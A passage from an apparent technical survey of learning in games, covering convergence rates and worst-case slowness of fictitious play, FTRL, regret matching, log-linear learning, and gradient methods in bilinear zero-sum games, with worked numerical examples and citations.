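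If the limit is pure, convergence is fast. Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action's score lead grows each round by about ηₙ times its payoff advantage, and the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially in that lead. With an advantage of 1 and ηₙ = 1/√n, the lead after 100 rounds is about 18.6, and another action's relative weight is about one in a hundred million. With ηₙ = 1/n, the lead is only 5.2 and the weight about 1 in 180. When ηₙ is proportional to 1/nᵇ with b below 1, the probability of playing another action falls at least as fast as a constant times e^(−c n^(1−b)). Slowly shrinking steps are therefore best, as far as the noise permits.

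The theorem doesn't by itself exclude a mixed limit. Cohen and colleagues add that if the errors perturb the scores in every direction, the limit is pure with probability one, because mixed equilibria are unstable.

### Only one's own payoff

A commuter usually learns only how long the chosen route took. A player with this limited information can still estimate the payoff of every action. The estimate for the chosen action is its realised payoff divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. If an action pays 1 and has a 1% probability, its estimate is 100 when it is chosen and zero otherwise. This estimate is correct on average, but its variance is 99, and the variance grows without limit as the probability shrinks.

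Exploration keeps the probabilities from getting too small, which limits how large the estimates can become. With a fixed f, the earlier theorem applies directly, but the players never stop exploring. If f is 0.1 in the coordination game, players who settle on A still choose B 5% of the time. Each could gain about 0.09 by always choosing A.

For play to reach an exact equilibrium, f must shrink, but slowly. Cohen and colleagues require that ηₙ/fₙ² tend to zero and that the sum of ηₙ²/fₙ over all rounds be finite. For example, ηₙ = 1/n^0.8 and fₙ = 1/n^0.3 satisfy both conditions. Players then explore with probability 13% in round 1,000 and 1.6% in round 1,000,000.

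Their paper states a third condition, that the drop from fₙ to fₙ₊₁ becomes negligible relative to ηₙ². As written, this contradicts the second condition, because each drop would eventually be smaller than ηₙ², so the relative drops would have a finite sum and f could never reach zero. The square is probably a misprint, since the example above satisfies the condition with ηₙ in place of ηₙ².

The theorem gives no rate for shrinking exploration. For zero-sum games in which players see only their own payoffs, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that average strategies can approach equilibrium at the rate t^(−1/2) after t rounds. For current strategies, the best possible rate is t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability.

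### Constant steps with random play

Shrinking step sizes average out the randomness of play, but with a constant step size the randomness never fades, and in some games it helps. D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, studied multiplicative weights with a constant step size when players see what each of their actions would have earned against the actions the others drew. They proved that for any strict equilibrium, the probability of playing it in the next round converges to either 0 or 1. If it converges to 1, the players play that equilibrium in every round from some point on.

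Play can lock in because each success makes players more likely to repeat the action that produced it. Suppose two players earn 1 for matching, start at even odds and use a step size of 1. Each time both choose A, the odds of A grow by a factor of e for each player. As they keep choosing A, the chance that either one switches falls geometrically, and the probability that they choose (A, A) in every round is about 9%.

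In coordination games where players earn a positive amount if all choose the same action and nothing otherwise, D'Andrea and colleagues proved that play converges to a strict equilibrium with probability one at any constant step size. This result covers the two drivers once we relabel one driver's roads. Palaiopanos and colleagues found that drivers who start identically and take large steps cycle forever, but those drivers respond to expected costs. Drivers who respond to the actual number of cars will eventually draw different roads often enough to stay on them.

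D'Andrea and colleagues leave convergence in other games largely open, but they severely restrict the possible limits. At a mixed limit, the actions a player uses must earn equal payoffs against every combination of actions the others might draw, not only on average. Otherwise the draws keep moving the strategies. The three drivers' tie meets this condition, but the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies does not.

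*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) proves convergence at a constant step size in symmetric games with two actions when players observe expected payoffs. It assumes that neither the game nor the starting strategies are degenerate. Some such condition is necessary, as the example of the cycling drivers shows.

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, added persistent noise to continuous-time FTRL. They proved that in any finite game, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time, and that only pure Nash equilibria can be limits. An example from D'Andrea and colleagues shows the mechanism. Row earns 1 whatever happens and tosses a fair coin each round, while Column earns 1 for matching Row. The difference between Column's scores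 for A and B is how many more times Row has played A than B, which is a random walk. With a step size of 1, a lead of 5 makes Column play the leading action with probability above 99%. The walk keeps crossing zero, so Column alternates forever between almost always playing A and almost always playing B. Noise thus pushes players towards pure strategies, but they need not stay there unless those strategies form a strict equilibrium.

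### Log-linear learning

The rules so far can settle at any pure equilibrium, including a poor one. Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993, favours the profile with the highest potential. In each round, one player chosen at random revises their action and the others repeat theirs. That player chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βu(a)), where u(a) is the payoff of a against the others' current actions. At β = 0 the choice is uniform, and for large β it is almost always a best response.

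In an exact potential game, the long-run share of time at each profile s is proportional to

e^(βΦ(s)).

To see why, take two profiles s and s′ that differ only in one player's action. When that player revises, the chance of moving from s to s′ divided by the chance of moving back is e^(β(Φ(s′) − Φ(s))). If the time shares are proportional to e^(βΦ), moves in the two directions balance. This holds for every such pair, so the shares stay constant. As with the ascent inequality, an ordinal potential isn't enough.

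| | Time at (A, A) | Time at (B, B) | Time mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

These are the shares for the coordination game that pays 2 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B). Play never settles at (A, A), because players choose every action with positive probability in every revision. Their occasional choices of the lower-paying action also let play leave (B, B). A larger β makes these choices rarer, so play spends a larger long-run share of rounds at (A, A) but takes longer to get there. Moving from (B, B) to (A, A) takes on the order of 300 rounds at β = 5 and about 40 at β = 3.

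Engineers like this property because they can choose the payoffs. If each machine's payoff is the value of the whole system minus the value the system would have with that machine on a fixed default action, the second term doesn't depend on what the machine does. The system's value is then an exact potential, and log-linear learning spends most of its time at the best configuration. In games that nobody designed, the outcome with the highest potential may not be the best one. For the three drivers choosing between a highway and a side street, the potential is highest at the split with a total delay of 12 minutes, though a total of 11 is possible.

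The rule requires players to revise one at a time and to know the payoff of every action. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, asked how far such requirements can be relaxed while play still favours maximisers of the potential. In a binary version, which needs less information, the reviser picks one alternative at random and compares its payoff only with that of the current action. The long-run shares stay the same because, for any two actions, a player using either one is equally likely to draw the other.

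*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves the first bounds on how long the rule takes to come within ε of the highest potential in general potential games. The time grows polynomially in 1/ε but exponentially in the number of players. Some such growth is unavoidable, since finding the maximum of a general potential is computationally hard. The bound for the binary version is only eight times larger. The paper also allows bounded errors in the payoffs, but its bound multiplies the size of the error by a factor exponential in the number of players, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny.

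### Continuous actions

Prices, transmission power and electricity output can vary continuously. Perkins and colleagues studied potential games in which each player picks a number from an interval. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over the interval, and even a best response may be hard to compute. They again use the smoothed response, with density proportional to e^(u(a)/λ). For example, if the payoff is −(a − 0.5)² and λ is 0.01, the response is roughly a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

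Each player keeps two things: an estimate of the payoff of every action, called the critic, and a mixed strategy, called the actor. In each round, the player does three things:

- draws an action from the actor and plays it;
- moves the critic a little towards the payoffs that all actions would have earned against the others' choices;
- draws one action from the smoothed response to the critic and shifts a little of the actor's probability onto it.

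The actor's steps shrink faster than the critic's, so the critic behaves as if it had already adjusted to the others' current strategies. The actor is necessary because payoff estimates alone cannot sustain an exact mixed equilibrium. All the actions in use there have the same expected payoff, so the estimates do not indicate how often to play each.

Perkins and colleagues proved that if payoffs change at a bounded rate with the actions, the actors converge with probability one to a connected set of profiles in which everyone plays a smoothed response to everyone else. The proof assumes that these sets are isolated from one another. For small λ, such profiles are approximate Nash equilibria that put most of their probability where the potential is high. Since players draw their actions from the actors, the result applies to the strategies they actually play, not only to their beliefs.

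The theorem doesn't establish that the limits are close to pure. Players must also know what every action would have earned in the interval, not only the payoffs they received. In congestion games, they can work this out from the load on each resource, without knowing who else is using it.

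## How long convergence takes in potential games

Many of the theorems so far guarantee that play settles eventually but give no bound on how long it takes. Fictitious play, for example, always approaches equilibrium in a finite potential game. But in one game with two players and ten actions each, it takes about eight quadrillion rounds to reach an equilibrium that players taking turns with best responses would reach in 18 moves.

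### A staircase of payoffs

A version with three actions is small enough to work by hand. Both players receive the payoff in the cell.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The payoffs 1 to 5 form a staircase, and from each step one player can reach the next by switching alone. The last step, (3, 3), is the only Nash equilibrium, because every other action can be eliminated in turn. Whatever Row does, Column does better with a 90–10 mix of actions 2 and 3 than with action 1. Without Column's action 1, Row's action 2 always beats action 1. Column's action 3 then beats action 2, and then Row's action 3 beats action 2.

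Suppose fictitious play starts at (1, 1) and each player keeps their current action in a tie. A lead in the table is the difference between two actions' total payoffs against the other player's past actions.

| Rounds | Play | Payoff to each | Who could gain 1 by switching | Lead of that player's current action over the better one, at the start | Rounds spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | Column | 0 | 1 |
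| 2–3 | (1, 2) | 2 | Row | 1 | 2 |
| 4–10 | (2, 2) | 3 | Column | 6 | 7 |
| 11–38 | (2, 3) | 4 | Row | 27 | 28 |
| 39 onwards | (3, 3) | 5 | nobody | | |

The better action's total payoff catches up by 1 per round, so the number of rounds in each stage is the lead plus one. The lead is large because the better action's total starts at zero. Row's action 3 has a payoff of 0 against Column's actions 1 and 2, so its total is still zero when round 11 begins. Row's action 2 would have earned 3 in each of the nine rounds in which Column played 2, or 27 in total.

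In a larger staircase, the stage with payoff k lasts

T(k) = (k − 1)[T(k − 1) + T(k − 2)] + 1

rounds. The next stages last 141, 846 and 5,923 rounds, and the growth is factorial because each stage is more than k − 1 times as long as the one before. If ties went to the new action instead, the first four stages would last 1, 1, 4 and 15 rounds, and later ones would be roughly half as long as here.

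With ten actions, the payoffs run from 1 to 19, and the stage with payoff 18 alone lasts 7.5 quadrillion rounds. At a billion rounds per second, going from payoff 1 to payoff 19 would take three months. For most of that time neither player changes actions, although in every round one of them could gain by switching.

### The general bound for fictitious play

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, were the first to prove such a bound for potential games. Their n × n payoff matrix puts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on along a path that spirals inwards from a corner, with zeros elsewhere. Listing the rows and columns in the order in which play first uses them turns the spiral into a staircase. They proved that, from the outer end of the spiral, the frequencies of fictitious play need at least on the order of

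4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴ + 1/(n√ε)

rounds to form an ε-Nash equilibrium when ε is small. Every turn of the spiral has four stages, and on turn ℓ the accumulated payoff that the next action must overcome grows by a factor of at least 4ℓ(4ℓ − 1)(4ℓ − 2)(4ℓ − 3). Multiplying these factors gives the first term, which is also a bound on how long actual play takes to reach the equilibrium. The second term covers the extra time that the averages need. In the three-action game, play is exactly at equilibrium from round 39, but at round 380 the earlier stages still make up a tenth of the history.

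The bound holds for every way of breaking ties. If the starting cell is random, the expected time is at least the bound divided by n², because the start is at the outer end with probability 1/n².

This result depends on how accurate an equilibrium we require. The player who can gain always gains exactly 1, while payoffs run up to 2n − 1. With ten actions and payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, that gain is 1/19, or about 0.053. Every profile on the path, including the first, is therefore a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. A staircase can keep play away from an ε-Nash equilibrium only if it has fewer than about 1/(2ε) actions, so its length is exponential in 1/ε and, at a fixed ε, does not keep growing with the size of the game.

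### A path through a hypercube

With many players the path can be far longer, even if each player has only two actions. In their 2026 paper on lower bounds for FTRL, Anagnostides and colleagues use a puzzle from coding theory called the snake in the box. If n players each choose 0 or 1, the profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each edge joins two profiles that differ in one player's choice. A snake is a path along the edges in which no two corners are adjacent unless one comes right after the other on the path. If every player's payoff is the profile's position on the snake, or zero off the snake, then at each corner of the snake before the last, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next corner.

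For three players, one snake is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, with payoffs 1 to 5. If each player chooses the action that would have earned them more in total so far, play spends 1, 2, 6 and 22 rounds on the first four corners and reaches the last in round 32. The third player switches to 1 after the first round and back to 0 after the 31st. When a player returns to an action, its earlier use slightly shortens the wait, but Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the stage with payoff k still lasts at least (k − 1)! rounds.

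Some snakes cover a constant fraction C of the cube's 2ⁿ corners, so fictitious play can take (C·2ⁿ)! rounds, which is doubly exponential in the number of players. This is the time to reach an accuracy of about 1/2ⁿ when payoffs are rescaled to at most 1. It isn't known whether FTRL with small steps can be as slow. Players who mix put some probability on corners off the path, which makes it harder to hide the rest of the path from them.

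### FTRL can stall far from equilibrium

FTRL's regularizer smooths the choice between actions, but the algorithm still uses the whole history of play. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in two-player potential games with m actions per player, FTRL can take 2^Ω(m log m) rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε polynomially small in m. The bound holds for both simultaneous and alternating moves, and for every regularizer that treats all actions alike, including the one that gives multiplicative weights. It also holds for step sizes of the form 1/t^α with 0 ≤ α < 1.

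Small step sizes keep players mixing, but not enough for them to discover the next action quickly. If an action's total payoff is γ below the best action's, FTRL plays it with probability at most R/(ηγ), where R is the range of the penalty. On the staircase, γ grows in proportion to t while η shrinks only like 1/t^α, so the bound still goes to zero. When one player finally switches, the switch takes about t^α rounds, but the other player needs about t rounds to react. With α = 1/2, that is about 100 rounds against 10,000 at round 10,000, ignoring constants. Play therefore climbs every step of the staircase in order. Players usually start by mixing uniformly, so the construction also has an extra row and column with negative payoffs, which push them to the foot of the staircase and hold them there.

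This is consistent with the ascent inequality because, under FTRL, strategies can change slowly even when a player has much to gain by deviating, which can't happen under projected gradient ascent. Anagnostides and colleagues call the points where play stalls spurious fixed points. Someone who stopped the algorithm when the strategies stopped changing would accept almost any step of the staircase as a solution.

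Whether FTRL can stall forever depends on the shape of the objective. In *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that in every finite potential game, from every starting point, FTRL with the squared-length penalty converges to a single Nash equilibrium in the limit of ever smaller steps. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Its proof requires the objective to be analytic, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. The expected potential of a finite game is a polynomial in the players' probabilities, so it is analytic.

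When the objective is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, FTRL can fail to ever get close to a stationary point. In one example, two coordinates trace a wave that slows down forever without settling. Another 1,024 coordinates start at zero, and the objective's slope in each is positive only while the wave passes through that coordinate's own narrow band. The bands cover the whole height of the wave, so at every late moment, increasing some coordinate would raise the objective at a rate bounded away from zero. But each coordinate's slope is negative for most of every cycle, so the running total of its slopes stays negative and FTRL leaves the coordinate at zero. Projected gradient ascent would start moving the coordinate as soon as its slope turned positive.

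### Lazy players who take turns

There is also an upper bound for players with long memories. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that players using any no-regret rule reach a 2ε-Nash equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds in any potential game if they update one at a time and are lazy. A lazy player adopts the strategy the rule proposes only if it would earn at least ε more than the current one against the others' current strategies.

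Laziness rules out the scripted cycles that no-regret players can follow forever in the matching game, since half of the moves in those cycles lower the mover's payoff. It also means there can be at most D/ε updates, where D is the range of the potential, because each update raises the potential by at least ε.

It remains to bound how long the players can go without an update. Suppose nobody has moved since round T and some player could gain 2ε. The payoff of each of that player's actions has been constant since round T, and every proposal the player rejects earns at least ε less than the best action. The player's regret against the best action may have been as low as a negative constant times T at round T, but it has since risen by at least ε per round. Under a no-regret rule, it cannot rise at this rate indefinitely, so the wait for the next update is at most a constant times T/ε. Each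 wait can therefore multiply the elapsed time by 1 + O(1/ε), and multiplying O(1/ε) such factors gives the bound.

As in the earlier staircase, the elapsed time grows by a factor of order 1/ε at each of about 1/ε steps, so the upper bound cannot be lowered much. Lazy players must also fix ε in advance, because they stop improving once they reach it.

### Regret matching and the line that changes it

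Regret matching plus differs from regret matching in a single line of code, which resets negative scores to zero. On the three-action staircase, starting from (1, 1), the two algorithms already behave very differently.

| | Regret matching | Regret matching plus |
|---|---|---|
| Row's score for action 3 when Column settles on action 3 | −24 | 0 |
| Rounds before Row first plays action 3 | 25 | 1 |
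| Play reaches (3, 3) in round | 39 | 9 |

Row's action 3 looked bad in the early rounds, and regret matching keeps its full accumulated negative score. Once Column settles on action 3, that score rises by only 1 per round, and Row makes no progress until it is positive. If the score is truncated at zero, one good round is enough to make it positive.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that regret matching can be exponentially slower than regret matching plus. In common-interest games with two players and m actions each, regret matching can need m^Ω(m) rounds to get within a polynomially small error of equilibrium, whether players move simultaneously or in turn, and whether they start from a pure profile or mix uniformly. A regret matching update is guaranteed to improve the player's payoff substantially only if the currently best action has a score of zero or more. This condition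 always holds under regret matching plus because its scores are never negative.

Regret matching plus needs only O(1/ε⁴) rounds. When players take turns and those who could gain at most ε don't update, each update raises the potential by at least ε² divided by the sum of the player's scores. With payoffs in a range of 1, that sum is at most m√t after t rounds. If every one of T rounds contains an update, the potential rises by at least ε²√T/m. It can rise by at most D, so T is at most (mD/ε²)². With ten actions, D = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is a million rounds. Multiplying all scores by a constant slightly below 1 in every round keeps them bounded, which improves the rate to 1/ε². With a factor of 0.9, the same example needs at most about 3,200 rounds. When players move simultaneously, the general bound is 1/ε⁴ if the scores start above a certain threshold and 1/ε⁸ if they start at zero.

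These bounds assume that the scores may grow like √t, and the 2025 paper left open whether they can do so in a potential game. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, showed that they can't if players take turns. Let r and r′ be a player's score vectors before and after an update, and let G be how much the update improves the player's payoff against the others' current strategies. They found an exact identity:

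2 × (sum of the new scores) × G = |r′|² − |r|² + |r′ − r|².

For example, in round 3 on the staircase, Column's scores go from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), and Column next plays an even mix of actions 2 and 3. This raises the payoff against Row's action 2 from 3 to 3.5. Both sides equal 2.

The identity implies that the length of the score vector can grow by at most √(m − 1) times G. When players take turns, G equals the rise in the potential, and these rises total at most D. If the score vector starts at zero, its length therefore never exceeds √(m − 1)·D, however long play lasts. Regret stays bounded too, and lazy players need only O(1/ε²) rounds. In the example where the earlier bound allowed a million rounds, the new bound allows about 950.

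Players who take turns but always update also get a 1/ε² rate. The constant in that rate depends on the path of play and can be very large if some player's first positive scores are tiny. Simultaneous play gets the better rate when all players have symmetric roles and start identically. Whether it does so in general is still open, because the players' separate gains need not add up to a rise in the potential.

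### Near-equilibria on average, and the speed of gradient steps

Actual play can converge slowly even when the average of play quickly approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. After 38 rounds of fictitious play on the three-action staircase, each player has earned 138. The best fixed action would have earned 140, so regret is 2, or about 0.05 per round. The average of play is therefore already about a 0.05-coarse correlated equilibrium, although in each of those 38 rounds some player could have gained 1 by switching actions. Regret never gets large because a player with a long memory switches when the new action's total payoff catches up with the old one's.

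The guarantee for regret matching is general. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) gives the classical proof, which tracks half the sum of the squared positive scores. The player's strategy is proportional to the positive scores, so the current round's regrets, weighted by those scores, sum to zero. Only the squares of the new regrets can then raise the total, by at most m/2 per round if the player has m actions and payoffs have a range of 1. Regret after T rounds is therefore at most √(mT), and m/ε² rounds are enough for an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds.

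Mirror descent with a smooth regularizer and small steps reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in O(1/ε²) rounds. On the ten-action staircase, the ascent inequality allows projected gradient ascent a step size of 1/36. A player whose better action has a payoff 1 higher then shifts 1/72 of the probability towards it in each round, regardless of earlier play. Each of the 18 moves takes at most 72 rounds, so the whole climb takes at most about 1,300.

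| Rule and assumptions | What it reaches | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, two players | Nash | exponential in the number of actions, in the worst case |
| Fictitious play, many players with two actions each | Nash | doubly exponential in the number of players, in the worst case |
| FTRL, two players | Nash | 2^Ω(m log m) in the worst case |
| Regret matching, two players | Nash | m^Ω(m) in the worst case |
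| Any no-regret rule, lazy and alternating | Nash | at most exp(O(1/ε²)) |
| Regret matching plus, lazy and alternating | Nash | at most O(1/ε²) |
| Mirror descent, smooth regularizer, small steps | Nash (best iterate) | at most O(1/ε²) |
| Regret matching, or FTRL with suitable steps | coarse correlated, on average | at most O(1/ε²) |

### What computational hardness rules out

The spiral games are easy to solve. A program can find the equilibrium by picking the largest entry in the payoff table, so the exponential times are due to the learning rules. Some other potential games are hard for every method because they have too many profiles to list. A game with 100 drivers and ten roads has 10¹⁰⁰ profiles, even though a short description of the delays defines the whole game.

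For games described in this way, finding a pure equilibrium is complete for PLS, a class of problems that always have a solution because a search that keeps improving must eventually stop. A fast method for finding one would give fast methods for the whole class. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, showed that finding a mixed equilibrium is also hard, because it is complete for the problems that lie in both PLS and PPAD, which is built around fixed points of continuous functions.

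If this class is as hard as researchers believe, no method can always find an equilibrium in time polynomial in both the length of the game's description and the number of correct digits. That includes learning rules whose updates are quick to compute. Gradient steps can still reach modest accuracy, with an error of 1/n in time polynomial in n. But with a bound of 1/ε², every further digit multiplies the time by 100, so three digits take about a million rounds and ten digits take about 10²⁰.

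In Babichenko and Rubinstein's hard games, the payoffs are made of pieces that each involve five players, and the resources need not be roads in a network. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) extends the result to drivers choosing paths through a road network, where each road's delay is proportional to the number of cars on it. The paper also extends it to networks of players with two actions each, where every link is a two-player common-interest game.

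Another limit on the speed of convergence holds without any unproven assumption. An uncoupled rule doesn't use the other players' payoffs, so players must learn about them from one another's behaviour. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) that two players with N actions each may have to exchange at least on the order of N^c bits to find an equilibrium, for some constant c > 0. With n players and two actions each, the requirement is 2^Ω(√n) bits. If players observe only each other's realised actions, each action carries at most log N bits, so the result implies a lower bound on the number of rounds. The bound relies on potential games in which the players' payoffs differ, because in a common-interest game each player already knows everyone's payoffs and could compute an equilibrium alone.

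### Worst cases and typical games

All of these lower bounds come from games built to converge slowly. A game drawn at random rarely contains a long staircase. By the earlier calculation for random potential games, players who take turns best-responding find a further improvement with probability about 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. A path of 18 moves, like the one in the ten-action staircase, therefore has a probability of about 1 in 18!, or 1 in six quadrillion.

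Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, studied games in which one player's payoffs are random and, in each cell, the other player has the same payoff with probability p and an independent one otherwise. The game is a common-interest game at p = 1, and the players' payoffs are unrelated at p = 0. For every positive p, best responses reach a pure equilibrium with probability approaching 1 as the number of actions grows. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best responses in two-player random potential games, by contrast, usually fall into a two-cycle. Both results are about best responses, and neither covers how long fictitious play or FTRL takes in a random game.

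The slow convergence doesn't depend on exact payoffs. Small changes to the payoffs of the staircase change the length of each stage but not the order in which play visits them, so theorems about almost every potential game include games like these. Swenson, Murray and Kar proved an exponential rate for best-response dynamics, which is consistent with this slowness because time in those dynamics grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Eight quadrillion rounds amount to only about 37 units of time.

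Regret matching and its variants do better in experiments than their worst case suggests. Anagnostides and colleagues describe tests by Tewolde and others on decision problems in which a single player forgets earlier information. In those tests, these methods, especially regret matching plus, clearly outperformed gradient-descent methods. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Ma and Gerber that reported fast convergence of regret matching in a class of congestion games.

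## Zero-sum bilinear games with unbounded actions

In a potential game, any player who raises their own payoff by changing their action also raises a function shared by all players. When Row's payoff is x'Ay and Column's is −x'Ay, no such function exists unless A is zero, and gradient steps that would converge in a potential game can circle or spiral outwards.

When x and y can be any real vectors, neither player's payoff can depend on their own action at an equilibrium, so the equilibria are the pairs (x, y) with Ay = 0 and A'x = 0. In the scalar game, with payoffs xy and −xy, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). At any point that is not an equilibrium, at least one player can gain an unlimited amount by deviating, so epsilon-Nash equilibrium can't measure how close play is to equilibrium. The results below use ordinary distance instead.

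Zero is always an equilibrium, so players don't need a learning rule to find it. But linear terms in the payoffs can move the equilibrium to a point the players don't know. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the real data are scattered around an unknown point v. The generator shifts random noise by a vector θ, and the discriminator scores samples with a vector w, for a payoff of w·(v − θ). At equilibrium, θ = v and w = 0. Measuring θ from v gives a game of the form above, but the generator has to learn v through play.

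### Circles and spirals

Suppose each player of the scalar game continuously adjusts in the direction that raises their own payoff. Then x changes at rate y, and y changes at rate −x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at rate 2xy − 2yx = 0, so play circles the equilibrium forever. Starting from (1, 0), one lap takes 2π units of time, and the average position after time T is within 2/T of the equilibrium.

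Real updates come in steps. If both players move at once,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η yₜ,  yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η xₜ.

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel, and the squared distance grows by a factor of exactly 1 + η² in every round. Each step follows the tangent to the circle and so ends outside it. With a step size of 0.1, a lap takes 63 rounds and ends 37% further out. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it. If the step size in round t is 1/t, the distance keeps growing but never doubles.

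The average actions don't converge under this rule either. Column's action in round t is (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/η, so Column's average over T rounds is (x_T − x₀)/(ηT), and Row's average has the same form. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the average is only 0.06 from the equilibrium after 63 rounds, but 1.4 away after 1,000. Gidel, Berard and colleagues proved that the average diverges for every constant step size in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). The usual guarantee that averages converge in zero-sum games assumes bounded payoffs, but here the payoffs grow as the actions spiral outward.

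### Taking turns

If Column waits to see Row's new action, the update for y becomes yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η xₜ₊₁. With a step size of 1, play from (1, 0) goes through (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1), and returns to (1, 0) in the sixth round. The actions average to the equilibrium (0, 0) over this cycle, but no round is played there.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain why such play neither escapes nor converges. In the scalar game, alternating steps leave the quantity

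x² + y² + η xy

unchanged. For step sizes below 2, the points that share a value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium. With η = 1/2, play from (1, 0) stays between 0.89 and 1.15 from the equilibrium forever. Bailey and colleagues state their condition so that it includes a step size of exactly 2, but there the ellipse opens into a pair of parallel lines. Play from (1, 0) goes to (1, −2), (−3, 4) and (5, −6), and keeps growing.

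In games with larger matrices, play may not repeat exactly. But alternating steps also preserve volume, and a volume-preserving process whose paths stay bounded returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point infinitely often. Bailey and colleagues compare this to planetary orbits, which physicists simulate with the same alternating scheme to conserve energy.

Alternation also keeps regret bounded. Each of Row's actions meets two of Column's, one before and one after Column's update. If both payoffs are counted, Row's regret against a fixed action u is at most |u − x₀|²/η, whatever Column does. Because play stays bounded, the average formula now gives an error of order 1/T. (*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a similar rate for averages when the strategy sets are bounded.) So players can have bounded regret and convergent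 averages while their actual play never gets closer to equilibrium.

### Stepping backwards on purpose

Gradient steps can still converge when the players update simultaneously, if some steps go the wrong way because their step sizes are negative. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, let the players have different step sizes, α for Row and β for Column, that may change from round to round. In the scalar game, one simultaneous update multiplies the area of any region of strategy pairs by 1 + αβ. If neither step size is ever negative, areas never shrink, so play cannot converge from every starting point.

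In their schedule, Row steps forward by h while Column steps backward by h, and in the next round they swap roles. Starting from (x, y), the first round gives (x + hy, y + hx), and the second gives

((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

Each round alone can increase the distance to the equilibrium, but the two together reduce it, and in the scalar game h = 1 reaches the equilibrium in two rounds. Shugart and Altschuler proved that for convergence the step sizes must sometimes be negative, differ between the players and vary over time. With a suitable sequence of values for h, the method is as fast on bilinear problems as any gradient-based method can be. It works well for computing an equilibrium, but it would be odd behaviour in an actual game, because in every round one player deliberately lowers their own payoff on a schedule agreed with the opponent.

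### Aiming at the next round

Another approach is to respond to where the opponent will be. In an implicit step, also called a proximal point step, both players use the payoffs of the round they are about to reach:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η yₜ₊₁,  yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η xₜ₊₁.

Going from the new point back to the old one is an ordinary simultaneous step with the direction flipped. That step always multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η², so the implicit step divides it by 1 + η². The implicit method therefore converges at any step size, and larger steps converge faster.

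The drawback is that each player needs to know the other's next action before the other has chosen it. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses a provisional action instead. Both players take a provisional gradient step, observe the payoffs there, then return to their starting point and take the real step using those payoffs. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for step sizes η below 1. Each update needs two observations of the payoffs, so in a repeated game it would take an extra round.

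The optimistic gradient method avoids the trial by extrapolating. If the payoff vector has just changed from uₜ₋₁ to uₜ, a natural forecast for the next round is uₜ + (uₜ − uₜ₋₁), which gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2η Ayₜ − η Ayₜ₋₁,  yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 2η A'xₜ + η A'xₜ₋₁.

The forecast works because the opponent also moves in small steps. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, showed that the extragradient and optimistic methods both match the implicit step up to an error that is small compared with η². This precision matters because the gain from the implicit step is of order η². The plain simultaneous step has an error of the same order, which is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

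Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026), in *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, place these steps on one scale. Suppose players respond to payoffs extrapolated n rounds ahead, along the line from the current round to the next. In the scalar game, the squared distance then changes by a factor of

(1 + (n − 1)²η²) / (1 + n²η²).

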